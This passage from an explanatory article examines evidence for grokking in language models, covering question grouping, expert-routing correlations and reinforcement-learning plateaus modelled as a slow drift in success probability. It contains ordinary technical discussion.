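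The sudden rise in test performance is partly a result of how Li and colleagues grouped the test questions. Each group contains questions that the model began to answer correctly and consistently at the same checkpoint. Accuracy on the group must therefore rise at that checkpoint, even if accuracy over all questions improves gradually. The delays may still be real, but the steepness of the jumps is weak evidence for grokking.

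They also measured which experts each text passed through. After memorisation, the routes of different texts became more alike, and each text's route became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures followed test accuracy closely, with absolute correlations of about 0.92 to 0.99. But these come from no more than ten checkpoints, and the reported rank correlations match the values that only four to six would give. Any two quantities that change steadily in one direction would correlate strongly over so few points. Both measures change while the loss on the memorised texts is flat, which is consistent with gradual reorganisation, but without an intervention the evidence is only correlational.

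### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long stretches with little success followed by sudden jumps. This pattern appeared in a 4-billion-weight model on program-writing puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls, and in a 14-billion-weight model on a different set of puzzles.

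Random search has a more literal role here, because the model samples its attempts at random. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, the problem provides no direction for learning. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem and makes 1,000 attempts per step. The first success takes 1,000 steps on average, and the search is memoryless unless training on other problems raises the chance.

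Once successes are frequent enough to learn from, a plateau can be a steady drift. In the simplest case, one adjustable score determines the chance of success p, and following the average gradient makes p grow at the rate

p² × (1 − p)².

If p rises from 0.1 to 50 per cent, it takes half of the total time to reach 0.2 per cent and 89 per cent of it to reach 1 per cent. The success rate would look flat for most of that time, although each step raised it on average. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) likewise attributes both the plateau and the jump to the gradient during training.

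A curve of success rates can't distinguish these two stages when the rate is close to zero in both. To tell them apart, one would need to count the rare successes or estimate p from many more attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes the plateau as exploration, but its success curves alone do not show how much of the plateau is spent waiting for a first success and how much is slow growth afterwards.

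Rewards do not guarantee progress either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems on which a model keeps receiving some positive rewards throughout training but never improves. The simple formula predicts growth in this situation, so it leaves out something that matters in real models. Occasional successes on a plateau are therefore not a reliable sign that a jump is coming.
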